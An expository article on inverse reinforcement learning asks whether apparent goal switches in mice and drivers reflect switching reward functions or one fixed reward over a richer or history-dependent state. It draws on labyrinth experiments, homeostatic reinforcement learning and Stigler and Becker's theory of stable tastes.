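# Telling switching rewards apart from a fixed reward with a richer state or a memory

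## Inferring rewards from behavior, and the example of a mouse in a maze

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) means inferring a reward function from observed behavior, given a model of how the agent chooses. A reward function assigns a number to each action the agent might take in each situation, with higher numbers for actions that benefit the agent more. Engineers use IRL to train robots from human demonstrations, and neuroscientists use it to infer what an animal wants when it has not been given a task. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. Its engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Economists have worked on the same problem since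 the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice, mostly to predict how people would respond to an untried policy.

Most IRL methods assume that a single reward function lies behind everything the agent does. Behavior often seems to contradict this assumption. For example, a mouse runs straight to a water spout, drinks, then walks away and ignores the spout for several minutes. Perhaps its goal changed. Perhaps its goal is the same but it is no longer thirsty, which a camera does not record. Or perhaps the spout is worth visiting only after some time away from it. All three explanations can fit the same tracks, but they can predict different behavior if the spout moved or never ran dry.

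### Markov decision processes and the softmax policy

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, the probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a mouse in a maze the states could be places and the actions turns. The agent's policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent wants the policy with the highest expected total of discounted reward, $r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \dots$

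Comparing whole futures one by one would be hopeless. The Bellman equation, which takes its name from the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the value $V(s)$ of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \max_{a}\Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s') \Big]$$

The quantity in brackets is the value of taking action $a$ now and acting well afterwards, usually written $Q(s,a)$. Suppose a drink is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, the episode ends with the drink, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The value is then 1 at the spout, 0.9 one step away, and $0.9^6$, or about 0.53, six steps away. The mouse behaves optimally if it steps toward the higher value at every junction.

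An agent that follows this equation does the same thing every time it is in the same state, apart from ties. Animals and people do not. IRL therefore usually assumes a softmax policy, in which better actions are more likely but none is certain:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\lambda\}}, \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\{Q(s,a)/\lambda\}$$

The second formula replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed maximum, and $\lambda$ sets how noisy the agent's choices are. Given two actions worth 1 and 0.5, the agent takes the better one 73 percent of the time if $\lambda$ is 0.5 and more than 99 percent of the time if it is 0.1.

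Machine learning researchers usually derive the softmax policy by giving the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Economists derive it from an agent that always takes its best action, but whose reward includes a small shock for each action. The agent can see these shocks and the observer cannot, so its choices look random to the observer. Rawat and Rust show that both derivations lead to the same choice probabilities when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution. Ordinary IRL therefore already allows for a hidden part of the state, but only a limited one. The shocks must be drawn fresh at every step and can depend on the past only through the recorded state, a restriction that Rawat and Rust attribute to computational convenience. Thirst does not fit this restriction, because a mouse that is thirsty at one junction will still be thirsty three junctions later.

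### The inverse problem and why many rewards fit

IRL infers the reward from the agent's behavior. An observer who watches for long enough can estimate the policy by counting how often the agent takes each action in each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, take the policy as known and ask which rewards could have produced it. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with anything an agent without noise does. Cao and colleagues note that Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, had already observed that the problem is ill-posed.

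Softmax choice helps somewhat, because the frequencies carry information about how much better one action is than another:

$$\lambda \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a'|s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

But $Q$ mixes what pays now with what pays later, and the frequencies do not separate the two. A mouse that turns left nine times in ten may like the left corridor, or it may like something at the far end. Cao and colleagues prove exactly how much freedom this leaves. Take any function $v(s)$ whatever. Then

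$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

is a reward for which $\pi$ is the optimal softmax policy and $v$ the value function, and every reward that yields $\pi$ has this form. A count of unknowns gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, the observer has $nk$ rewards to find and only $n(k-1)$ independent choice probabilities to find them from. That leaves $n$ numbers free, one for every state.

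Setting $v$ to zero gives $r = \lambda \log \pi$, so the reward for each turn is a constant times the logarithm of how often the mouse takes it. This reward fits the data perfectly and amounts to a description of habit. All the rewards in the family predict the same behavior in the maze where the data came from, but their predictions can differ once the transitions change, for example if someone opens a wall. Analysts usually choose among them by assuming that the reward follows a simple formula with few parameters, or by fixing the reward of one reference action in every state. Rawat and Rust call the second assumption "far from innocuous", since a wrong value makes the inferred rewards wrong without worsening the fit. More varied data also help. Cao and colleagues prove that watching the same agent in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the reward up to a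 constant.

Their theorem supplies a reward for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. Even if an agent seems to change goals, a single reward therefore fits its behavior exactly as long as its choice probabilities depend only on the recorded state. Evidence against a single reward can arise only if those probabilities change between visits to the same recorded state, or if the analyst has restricted the reward to a form too simple for the behavior.

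### What the modeler counts as the state

A process has the Markov property if, once the current state and action are known, nothing earlier helps to predict the next state or reward. Whether the property holds depends on what the modeler includes in the state. Suppose a water port gives one drop and then stays dry for 90 seconds. If the state is only the mouse's location, the property fails, because whether a nose poke at the port brings water depends on when the last drop came. The property holds if the state also includes the number of seconds since that drop.

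Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on both the reward and how the world is described. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this in a model of animal behavior in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*. They let the reward depend on the last $L$ states, so it is history-dependent with respect to the animal's current state, and then compute with it by treating each run of $L$ states as one larger state. A recorded state with further variables attached, such as recent places, elapsed time or thirst, is usually called an augmented state.

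If the state is too small, IRL can infer a reward that matches the average behavior but is still wrong. Suppose that a mouse at a certain junction turns toward the water 90 percent of the time when thirsty and 30 percent of the time when not, and that it is thirsty on half of its visits. An observer who records only location will see it turn toward the water 60 percent of the time. IRL will then infer a reward that reproduces this rate exactly but describes a mouse with a mild, constant interest in water, even though the real mouse's interest changes with thirst. The error shows up in the order of the choices. Thirst lasts, so the turns toward water will come in clusters, whereas a softmax policy over location alone makes the choice on each visit independent of the one before.

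Clusters like these can lead an observer to say that the goal has changed. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015), Nguyen, Low and Jaillet addressed an open question that they credit to the earliest IRL papers: if behavior is strongly inconsistent with optimality, can one find "locally consistent" reward functions for particular regions of the state space? Their example is a driver who sets out for lunch by the highway and changes to another route when an electronic toll comes into effect. They say the driver has switched from one intention to another, each with its own reward function. Someone else could say that the driver disliked paying all along, and that the state should include whether the toll is on.

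Nguyen and colleagues divide the mouse's trajectory into segments, so that different rewards can apply to different parts of it, even parts that pass through the same places. Dividing the maze into regions, each with its own reward, would not be enough, because the mouse uses the same corridor to reach the water and to leave it.

### Ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth

*Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment whose recordings IRL researchers have since used to test their models. A tunnel connected a mouse's home cage to a dark maze that branches six times on the way to any dead end. The maze has 63 three-way junctions and 64 dead ends, which the paper calls nodes, for a total of 127. At one dead end, a port gave about 30 microliters of water when a mouse poked it, and then nothing for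 90 seconds. Ten mice had gone without water for up to a day and could drink only there. Each had the maze to itself for seven hours of one night, with food in the cage and no training or handling, while an infrared camera below the floor recorded its movements. Another ten mice had water in the cage and got none from the port. One of them hardly entered the maze, and the researchers excluded it.

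All ten thirsty mice found the port within 2,000 seconds. After about ten drinks they could navigate there efficiently from the entrance, which takes six correct choices in a row. Late in the night, about three quarters of these trips had no wrong turn. Scent trails do not explain this. When the experimenters rotated the maze, or only its floor, by 180 degrees, three of the four mice tested went to the correct port before trying the place where a trail would have led. So a modeler can reasonably assume that an experienced mouse knows where it is.

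The mice kept exploring the maze after they had learned the way to the water. They went exploring after about 90 percent of their drinks, and over the night they spent 84 percent of their time in the maze exploring it. About half of their trips from the cage began with a run to the water port. Many of the fast runs late in the night got them no water because the port was still in its time-out.

Rosenberg and colleagues sort the mice's behavior in the maze into three modes according to the paths they take. A direct walk to the water is "drink", a direct walk to the exit is "leave", and everything else is "explore". A mouse that takes a wrong turn on its way to the water counts as exploring until it is back on course. In a switching-reward model, by contrast, the mode is a hidden label for which reward function is in force, and the analyst has to infer it. Agreement between the two kinds of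 mode would be encouraging, but the path labels are not an independent record of what the mouse wanted.

The mice explored in a regular pattern, preferring to keep going forward and to alternate left and right turns. Rosenberg and colleagues best predicted the next turn at a junction by using the current place and about three places before it, which cut the uncertainty from 1.59 bits (three equally likely choices) to about 1.24. Mice with plenty of water had nearly the same turning habits as thirsty ones, so thirst probably doesn't explain this part of the history dependence.

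The mice's behavior also doesn't fit the idea that curiosity is a need that builds up, like hunger. They were most likely to go back into the maze almost immediately after returning to the cage, and the rate then fell by a factor of four within a minute. If the need had built up in the cage, they should have been most likely to go back after a long stay.

Some changes in the mice's behavior had to do with what they knew. In one mouse, long direct runs to the water from deep inside the maze became five times as frequent at around 2,070 seconds, well after it had begun drinking regularly. At least five of the ten thirsty mice showed similar jumps. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) ran mice through a reconfigurable labyrinth and suggest from their modeling that much of the learning happens before the first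 reward. An observer who left the mouse's knowledge out of the state could easily mistake a sudden increase in direct runs for a new goal.

The recordings contain every step and the time of every drink, but no measurement of thirst. In a typical stretch of the night, the mouse drinks, leaves the port, wanders, goes home to the cage and comes back. On the switching view, it wanted water, then wanted to explore, then wanted to be home, and each goal had its own reward function. On the fixed-reward view, the mouse had one reward function throughout, which depended on its location, its thirst and the port's timer, and it left because a mouse that has just drunk gains little by waiting at a dry port. If the reward depends on history, the port is worth less to a mouse that was there a moment ago than to one arriving from the far side of the maze. A reward machine, which is a finite automaton that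 stores the relevant history in a small memory, could do the same with two nodes, "port ready" and "port empty", and give a reward for a visit only in the first.

These readings overlap. Ke and colleagues model behavior with switching rewards, but they explain why a mouse would switch back to seeking water by saying that a mouse far from the port has probably been away for some time and may be thirsty again.

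## The view that the reward itself switches

A switching-reward model makes the switching view precise by adding a finite set of hidden modes to the MDP. Each mode $z$ has its own reward function $r_z(s,a)$ and its own policy $\pi_z(a|s)$, and the mode can change at any step. In the model of Ke and colleagues, the probability of the next mode depends on the current mode and on where the animal is:

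$$P(z_{t+1}=z' \mid z_t=z,\ s_t=s) = T(z'|z,s)$$

Suppose a mouse has a water mode and a home mode. It switches from water to home only at the port, with probability 0.5 per step, and from home to water only in the cage, with probability 0.02 per step. The mouse will run to the port, stay for about two steps, go home, rest for about 50 steps and set out again. Two rewarding places and two switching probabilities are enough to produce this cycle.

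The policy for each mode comes from a separate Bellman equation:

$$Q_z(s,a) = r_z(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V_z(s')$$

A mouse in water mode therefore values its whole future by the water reward, as if the mode would never end. It shows no anticipation, meaning that it does not act now in view of what its mode or need will be later. This is a strong assumption, but it keeps the rewards simple, because the water reward has to explain only the runs to water. Michini and How (2012) argued more generally, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that if an analyst divides the observations into smaller groups, much simpler reward functions can explain them.

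The argument works only if the analyst limits the switching, because a reward that could change freely at every step would fit any behavior. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with this by selecting rewards that switch as rarely as possible, or that share a small set of features.

### The driver and the toll

Early methods for inferring several rewards sorted whole trajectories into groups and gave each group one reward. Surana and Srivastava (2014), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Switched Markov Decision Processes*, let behavior switch between simpler MDPs over time. A year later, Nguyen and colleagues published a version that also models what triggers a switch, such as the toll in their example of the lunchtime driver. Most later work cites both papers.

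Their model uses two kinds of features. Fixed features of a road, such as its type and its distance from the destination, determine the reward. Changeable features $\varphi_s$, such as whether the toll is on, determine the probability of a switch through a generalized linear model:

$$T(z'|z,s) = \frac{\exp(\omega_{zz'}\cdot\varphi_s)}{1+\sum_{\bar z\neq z_0}\exp(\omega_{z\bar z}\cdot\varphi_s)}$$

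This formula holds for every new mode $z'$ except a reference mode $z_0$, which receives the remaining probability. With two modes, it is ordinary logistic regression. The weights $\omega$ apply to features rather than places, so the model can predict switches in places where nobody has watched the agent.

In one of their simulations, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with barriers on some squares has the goal of either reaching a destination or returning to its starting point. The features are (1, 1) at a barrier and (0, 1) elsewhere, and the weights for staying on course are (−11, 12). At a barrier the weighted sum is 1, so the formula gives a probability of $e/(1+e)$, or 73 percent, that the agent stays on course, and it turns back 27 percent of the time. Without a barrier the sum is 12, and the agent turns back about six times in a million.

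Nguyen and colleagues fit the model with expectation-maximization. Starting from a guess, the algorithm computes how probable each mode is at each step, given the whole trajectory. It then re-estimates each mode's reward, giving more weight to the steps that probably belong to that mode, re-estimates the switching probabilities, and repeats. The result can depend on the starting guess, so they try 20 and keep the best. The Viterbi algorithm then finds the most probable sequence of modes, which estimates when each switch happened. The analyst has to choose the number of modes in advance.

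In the barrier simulation, Nguyen and colleagues removed every trajectory that met a barrier on one particular square, and the fitted model's estimate of the switching probability there was still close to the true value. In a second simulation, the agent preferred either land or water and could change its preference at only two squares, with probabilities of 0.7 in one direction and 0.5 in the other. In both simulations, the switching model predicted behavior almost as well as the true model and clearly better than a method with one reward per trajectory. Because these agents were built to switch, the simulations show that the method can recover switches that exist, but not whether real agents make them.

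They also fitted the model to GPS traces from 59 Singapore taxis that drove between the same two points over a network of 193 road segments. They chose two modes because two of the rewards came out similar when they used three. In the first mode, distance from the destination has a weight of −49, and Jalan Bukit Merah, the road on the shortest route, has a weight of 35.7. They interpreted this as an intention to drive straight there. In the second mode, distance has a weight of only −9.2 and Depot Road has the largest weight, 30.5, which they interpreted as an intention to make a detour. Drivers almost never left the direct mode, but they tended to leave the detour mode at high speed and stay in it at low speed.

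The switching model again fitted better than one reward per trajectory. However, Nguyen and colleagues scored each model on all 59 traces, including those they had fitted it to. Since the simpler method is a special case of the switching model, the switching model's extra flexibility alone would improve its score somewhat.

### Can the driver plan for the switch?

One reviewer of the paper asked why the current mode could not be another part of the state. Another asked why taxi speed affected the switches and not the reward. Nguyen and colleagues answer both questions in Remark 1 of the paper.

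The agent knows the fixed features of every road before it sets out, but it learns a road's changeable features only when it gets there, and these may vary over time in a way it does not know. Without them it cannot compute the probability of switching at a road it has not yet reached, even if it knows the weights $\omega$ exactly. A Bellman equation over places and modes would need those probabilities for every road. The agent therefore cannot plan for its own switches, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the problem does not reduce to ordinary IRL with a single reward. The agent can instead work out one policy per mode in advance, then switch modes or not at each road after seeing its features.

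Remark 1 is thus a claim about what the agent knows, and it fails if the agent can forecast the trigger. Tolls in Singapore are easy to forecast. In *Revised ERP Rates from 23 March 2026*, the country's Land Transport Authority sets charges by half-hour slot and encourages motorists to plan their journeys and consider other routes. On 25 May 2026, it announced in *Revised ERP Rates from 2 June 2026* that charges on several congested stretches would go up by a dollar on 29 June.

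Suppose the highway takes 20 minutes and the other road takes 30, and the driver would give up 15 minutes to avoid the toll. With the toll on, the highway is equivalent to a 35-minute drive, so a driver who knows the toll will be on takes the other road from the start. This driver dislikes paying as much as one who turns off halfway, but never appears to change goals. A driver who knows only how often the toll is on can also choose in advance. If it is on half the time, the highway is equivalent to 27.5 minutes on average and is the better choice, but if it is on four days in five, the average rises to 32 and the other road is better.

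Remark 1 itself allows for this, since it requires that the agent know neither the features nor their distribution. If the agent does know the distribution, and each visit to a road is a fresh draw from it, the agent can average over the possible features:

$$\bar T(z'|z,s) = \sum_{\varphi} P(\varphi|s)\,T(z'|z,\varphi)$$

These are ordinary transition probabilities, and the agent can plan with them. If the features last, as a toll does, the state has to include them as well.

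The taxi data are a weak example of an unforeseeable trigger. In their response to the reviewers, Nguyen and colleagues say that a driver can observe the taxi's speed on a road only while driving on it. But they attribute the low speed in one trace to the slip road running uphill, which a driver who takes that road regularly would know.

The premise is more plausible for an accident around the next bend, or for a visitor who has never heard of the toll. Even then, the driver's reward need not have changed. A driver who has always disliked paying and did not expect the toll will make a new plan on seeing the sign. Remark 1 explains why the driver did not avoid the highway earlier, and a fixed reward is compatible with that. Nguyen and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that more features would sometimes let one reward explain everything, but said they were concerned with the cases where no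 single reward does. Mathematically, such cases are rarer than they sound, because the theorem of Cao and colleagues gives a single reward over places and modes together for any softmax-like switching policy, though that reward may be complicated.

### Sudden switches or drifting weights

A reward can also change without switching. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, describe the reward at time $t$ as a weighted sum of a few "goal maps", each of which assigns a fixed reward to every place:

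$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\,u_k(s)$$

In Dynamic IRL, the method of Ashwood and colleagues, the maps $u_k$ stay the same and the weights $\alpha_{k,t}$ drift in small random steps. They chose this form because they expect thirst, hunger and fatigue to change slowly compared with individual decisions. The model assumes that at each moment the animal plans as if the current weights would last forever, so, like the switching models, it leaves out any anticipation of changes in the reward.

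Models with discrete modes assume that only one goal controls behavior at a time, while models with drifting weights assume that all the goals influence it at once. Suppose that one place offers 1 unit of water and no shelter, another offers 1 unit of shelter and no water, and a third offers 0.6 of each. A mouse that switches between a water mode and a shelter mode prefers the first place in water mode and the second in shelter mode, and never prefers the third. A mouse that gives each need a weight of 0.5 values the places at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, so it prefers the third.

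Ashwood and colleagues fitted Dynamic IRL to 200 similar trips by the thirsty mice in the labyrinth and found a water map and a home map. The water port was the most rewarding place at first, but after about six seconds home became more rewarding than the port. They attribute the change to satiation and fatigue. For the mice that were not thirsty, they found a home map and an "explore" map, which gave a high reward to many places in the maze and a low one to the cage.

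These gradual curves are weak evidence that any one mouse changed gradually. The method gives all trips the same weights at a given time after the start. If every mouse switched abruptly, but some after four seconds and others after eight, the shared weights would still change gradually.

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, argue that steps describe the changes better than drift does. In their model, the next mode depends only on the current one. With two modes, named "thirsty" and "tired", it predicted the thirsty mice's labyrinth trips better than Dynamic IRL did. Part of this advantage may come from how they estimate rewards, because in their simulation their method also did better when both methods were limited to a single fixed reward.

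Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, object to assigning a single label to each moment. A mouse can sniff while it walks, and grooming its back and grooming its side share many forelimb movements. They model behavior as a changing mixture of components, several of which can be active at once. Their examples are strongest for bodily movement. But they too assume that a mouse in a maze switches among strategies with distinct rewards.

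### Mice that are hungry and thirsty at once

The best evidence for discrete goals comes from an experiment that did not use IRL. Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, placed hungry and thirsty mice in front of two equally accessible spouts, one for food and one for water. An odor signaled that both were available, and the mouse's first lick decided which one it got. The mice chose the same spout many times in a row, about 16 times on average according to the fitted distribution, and then suddenly switched. A mouse that always served its greater need would soon bring the two needs into balance and then alternate regularly. When the two needs were roughly equal, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90 percent of the time.

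The last choice predicted the next one better than the mouse's current needs did. This comparison depends on how well Richman and colleagues measured need, which they did indirectly, taking thirst to be the amount of water the mouse would go on to collect before it stopped. In a second test that does not rely on this measure, they activated thirst neurons for ten seconds at a time in mice that were only hungry. The mice sometimes switched to water and sometimes kept eating. When they switched, they kept choosing water for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended.

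Recordings from many brain regions also suggested that the mouse had a lasting internal goal. Activity in the second before the odor predicted what the mouse would choose, and about 20 percent of the neurons carried information about the choice. The prediction failed just before a switch, which would be odd if the activity only reflected the last reward. Richman and colleagues conclude that hunger and thirst make some goals more stable than others, rather than directly controlling each choice, and that random fluctuations in brain activity cause the switches between goals.

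A persistent goal that changes at random, with odds that depend on need, closely resembles a mode in a switching-reward model. It is less clear that each goal has its own reward function. A mouse with one fixed reward might also stick to its current plan if changing plans reduced its reward.

### Named goals without a cause

When a switching model fits, it gives the observer a short list of goals that people can name and the time of each switch. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, could pinpoint when one taxi driver gave up the detour, on turning into Alexandra Road, and ask what was different there. A neuroscientist can line up the inferred switches with brain recordings. The names need some care, though. Zhu and colleagues called a mode "thirsty" only because its policy led to the water port.

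A switching probability describes how often the mouse goes from "thirsty" to "tired", and adding location or speed shows when this is more likely, but neither explains why the mode changes. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, go further and let the mode depend on a learned summary of everything that has happened so far, which also improved their predictions for the labyrinth mice. They argue that drifting weights miss abrupt changes and that memoryless switching misses the effects of accumulated experience, such as fatigue. Their test case is a simulated agent that grows frustrated. Each barrier adds 1 to a hidden counter $c$, and the agent switches goals with probability $0.15c$, up to a limit of 0.9, after which the counter returns to zero. The chance of switching is therefore 15 percent after one barrier and 60 percent after four.

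In this simulation the cause of the switch is the counter, and a modeler could put the counter in the state.

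## The view that one fixed reward acts on a richer state

The frustrated agent in the simulation by Sheng and colleagues changes goals because of a counter that an observer cannot see. On the fixed-reward view, most apparent changes of goal have a hidden cause like this, and the reward need not have changed as well. The reward function is $r(s,x,a)$, where $s$ is the recorded state and $x$ is something the observer did not record, such as thirst, skill or a belief. The function stays the same while $x$ changes over time.

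The agent's actions affect $x$ according to the transition probabilities $p(s',x'|s,x,a)$. The agent may know these probabilities, and can then plan with them. A mouse that drinks becomes less thirsty, and a mouse that expects to be thirsty later can stay near the water.

### How an optimal choice comes to look random

The shocks in the economists' derivation of the softmax policy are one example of a hidden $x$. Rawat and Rust make the general point that an optimal deterministic rule looks random to anyone who sees only part of the state. The agent follows the rule $\delta(s,x)$, but the observer sees only $s$ and therefore finds the frequencies

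$$\pi(a|s) = \sum_x p(x|s)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(s,x)=a]$$

where the last term is 1 if the rule picks action $a$ and 0 if it does not. Suppose that thirst has ten levels, that a mouse at a certain junction turns toward the water whenever its thirst is at level 5 or above, and that it arrives equally often at every level. The observer will see it turn toward the water 60 percent of the time, although nothing about the mouse is random. Since thirst lasts, each cluster of such turns will look like a mode.

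The usual requirement that shocks be drawn anew at every step rules out thirst, which persists from one step to the next. Rawat and Rust describe two kinds of methods that avoid this requirement. Some let the shocks persist but are slow to compute. Bayesian methods do not need the requirement because they can simulate the hidden variables together with the unknown parameters.

The formula shows that a fixed reward is compatible with variable behavior, whatever $x$ is. The view therefore has content only if the modeler specifies what $x$ is and how it changes.

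### Thirst as distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the needs of the body. Each bodily variable $h_i$, such as water or glucose, has a set point $h_i^*$. The animal's drive $D$ is its distance from all the set points together, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

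$$D(H_t) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}, \qquad r(H_t,K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t+K_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the current state of the body, $K_t$ is what the outcome adds to it, and $n > m > 1$. With $n=4$, $m=2$ and a single need, the drive is the squared distance from the set point. If a mouse is 10 units short of water, a drink that supplies 2 units lowers the drive from 100 to 64, a reward of 36. If the mouse is 2 units short, the same drink lowers the drive from 4 to 0, a reward of 4. If the mouse is already at its set point, the drink takes it 2 units past that point, and the reward is −4. A single reward function can therefore explain why a mouse runs to the spout, drinks and then walks away.

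The value of a drink also depends on the mouse's other needs. If the mouse that is 10 units short of water is also 10 units short of food, the same drink is worth about 23 instead of 36. Keramati and Gutkin use this property to explain why hunger suppresses interest in other things.

They also prove that an animal that maximizes this reward keeps its body as close to the set point as it can. Adding up the rewards along a path that ends at the set point gives

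$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\dots = D_0-(1-\gamma)\,(D_1+\gamma D_2+\gamma^2 D_3+\dots)$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is the same for every path, so if $\gamma$ is below 1, the path with the most reward also has the lowest total discounted drive. We therefore cannot tell from behavior whether a mouse gets a reward for each drink or a small penalty for every moment of thirst. Both rewards belong to the family that Cao and colleagues described, with $v$ equal to the drive.

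For small drinks, the reward is roughly the size of the drink multiplied by the steepness of the drive curve. It therefore resembles the reward in Dynamic IRL, where a changing weight multiplies a fixed map of where the water is. But the weight in Dynamic IRL drifts at random, while drinking lowers thirst and going without water raises it. The two rewards also differ for large drinks. To a mouse that is 2 units short, drinks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units are worth 3, 4, 3, 0 and −5. If thirst only multiplied a fixed value of water, a larger drink would always be worth more. Keramati and Gutkin propose this difference as a test.

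An animal with a homeostatic reward can also prepare for a need that it does not have yet. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature was significant on the first day and gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. In the simulation, an agent could either start a warming response after the cue or do nothing. It learned to start the response because this kept its temperature closer to the set point over the following day. In a switching model where the animal plans as if its current mode will last forever, the animal has no reason to act before the need arises. But the warming response is a reflex, so it does not show that animals plan their choices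 this way. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals could also learn to press a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold.

A second experiment involves two hidden variables. Thirsty animals could peck a key for water. In one group the water came by mouth, and the animals' rate of pecking rose and then fell. In the other group the same amount went directly into the stomach, and the animals never started pecking regularly. Yet when water came by both routes, the animals stopped after the same total amount, whatever the proportions. Keramati and Gutkin therefore distinguish between what an animal expects from a drink, which it learns by taste, and what the water does to its body. They attribute the rise in pecking to learning and the fall to satiation. An observer who recorded only the pecks might have inferred that the animal adopted a new goal and later gave it up.

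Researchers can measure bodily need, which is an advantage over a hidden mode, but the theory still has adjustable terms. To explain why people and animals overeat very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$ that does not depend on need. With a squared drive, a bonus $T$ for food that supplies $K$ units has exactly the same effect as a set point that is higher by $T/2K$, or an animal that underestimates its own level by $T/2K$, so nobody can tell the three apart from choices alone.

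The theory also fits some of the mouse data badly. If a mouse is 10 units short of both food and water and drinks 2 units, a second drink is worth about 12, while the same amount of food is worth about 28. A mouse that always took the larger reward would therefore go to the food, but the mice that Richman and colleagues studied usually repeated their last choice. The theory doesn't cover exploration either, which took up most of the labyrinth mice's time in the maze. Keramati and Gutkin say that it applies only to rewards with a bodily system that regulates them, and they leave novelty and social rewards for later work.

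### Fixed tastes and a stock of experience

The economists Stigler and Becker (1977) had made a similar argument about people decades earlier. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they propose that tastes are stable over time and much the same in everyone. They say an economist who explains a change in behavior by a change in taste has given up on the problem and should look for a change in prices or incomes instead.

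People often change what they consume when shop prices and incomes have not changed. Stigler and Becker deal with this by redefining what people want. In their model, households do not want concerts or records as such. They want "commodities" such as music appreciation, which they produce from goods, time and skill:

$$U = U(M,Z), \qquad M = M(t_m,S_m), \qquad S_{m,j} = h(M_{j-1},M_{j-2},\dots,E_j)$$

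Utility $U$ depends on music appreciation $M$ and on other commodities $Z$. Appreciation depends on listening time $t_m$ and on a stock of skill $S_m$, which Stigler and Becker call consumption capital. The stock in period $j$ is a function $h$ of past appreciation and education $E_j$. The stock can change from period to period while the functions $U$, $M$ and $h$ stay fixed.

Stigler and Becker's main case is the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. They say that the taste stays constant and the cost of appreciation falls. Suppose a listener's time is worth $20 an hour. A novice gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of music, so a unit costs $20. With experience, the same listener gets four units from an hour, so a unit costs $5. If the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, the listener now consumes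 eight times as much appreciation and spends twice as many hours on it. If the elasticity is 0.5, the listener consumes twice as much appreciation in half as many hours. Stigler and Becker also count the skill that listening adds for later years, which gives young people a reason to listen more than they would for today's enjoyment alone.

They treat heroin as the reverse case. The commodity is "euphoria", and using heroin reduces the stock that helps produce it. If a dose yields a quarter as much euphoria as before, euphoria costs four times as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, the user consumes half as much euphoria but twice as much heroin.

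An observer who counted hours of music and doses of heroin would see both double with experience and might conclude that both tastes had grown. Stigler and Becker suggest distinguishing the cases by how demand responds to price, which an analyst can estimate from past changes in the price of the inputs. Use grows with exposure to music only if the response is strong, and with exposure to heroin only if it is weak. A tax on a harmfully addictive good will therefore mostly take money from addicts and do little to reduce their consumption. Economists later developed this argument into the theory of rational addiction.

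Nobody observes the consumption capital, though. An article in Mises Daily, an online publication of a free-market institute, objects that Stigler and Becker have defined changes of taste out of existence by describing each one as a change in capital. It also points out that one could replace all their fixed tastes with a single taste for an invented substance, "tractability", and explain all behavior by changes in the capital stocks. In the music example, with an elasticity of 1.5, listening hours are proportional to the square root of skill. A modeler could therefore fit any record of hours perfectly with a constant taste by setting skill in each year equal to the square of the hours.

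Stigler and Becker had already answered part of this objection. Tastes, they write, have "endless degrees of freedom", while prices and incomes must obey the theory of demand, including the rule that people buy less of something when its price rises. Their model also restricts the stock, because $h$ makes it depend on past consumption and education. A modeler who has written down $h$ cannot explain a fall in listening hours during a year of concerts by assuming that the listener's skill collapsed. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by how useful its explanations are.

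This is a good reply as long as the modeler commits to the function $h$ before seeing the data. Heroin has a street price, but the price of a unit of euphoria depends on a stock and on $h$, which the modeler has to infer from the behavior the theory is meant to explain. Stigler and Becker also say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart, a difference people usually put down to taste. In *Accounting for Tastes*, Becker (1996) later divided the capital into a personal stock, built up by past experience, and a social stock, built up by the influence of other people. This lets the theory explain peer pressure but adds another unobserved variable.

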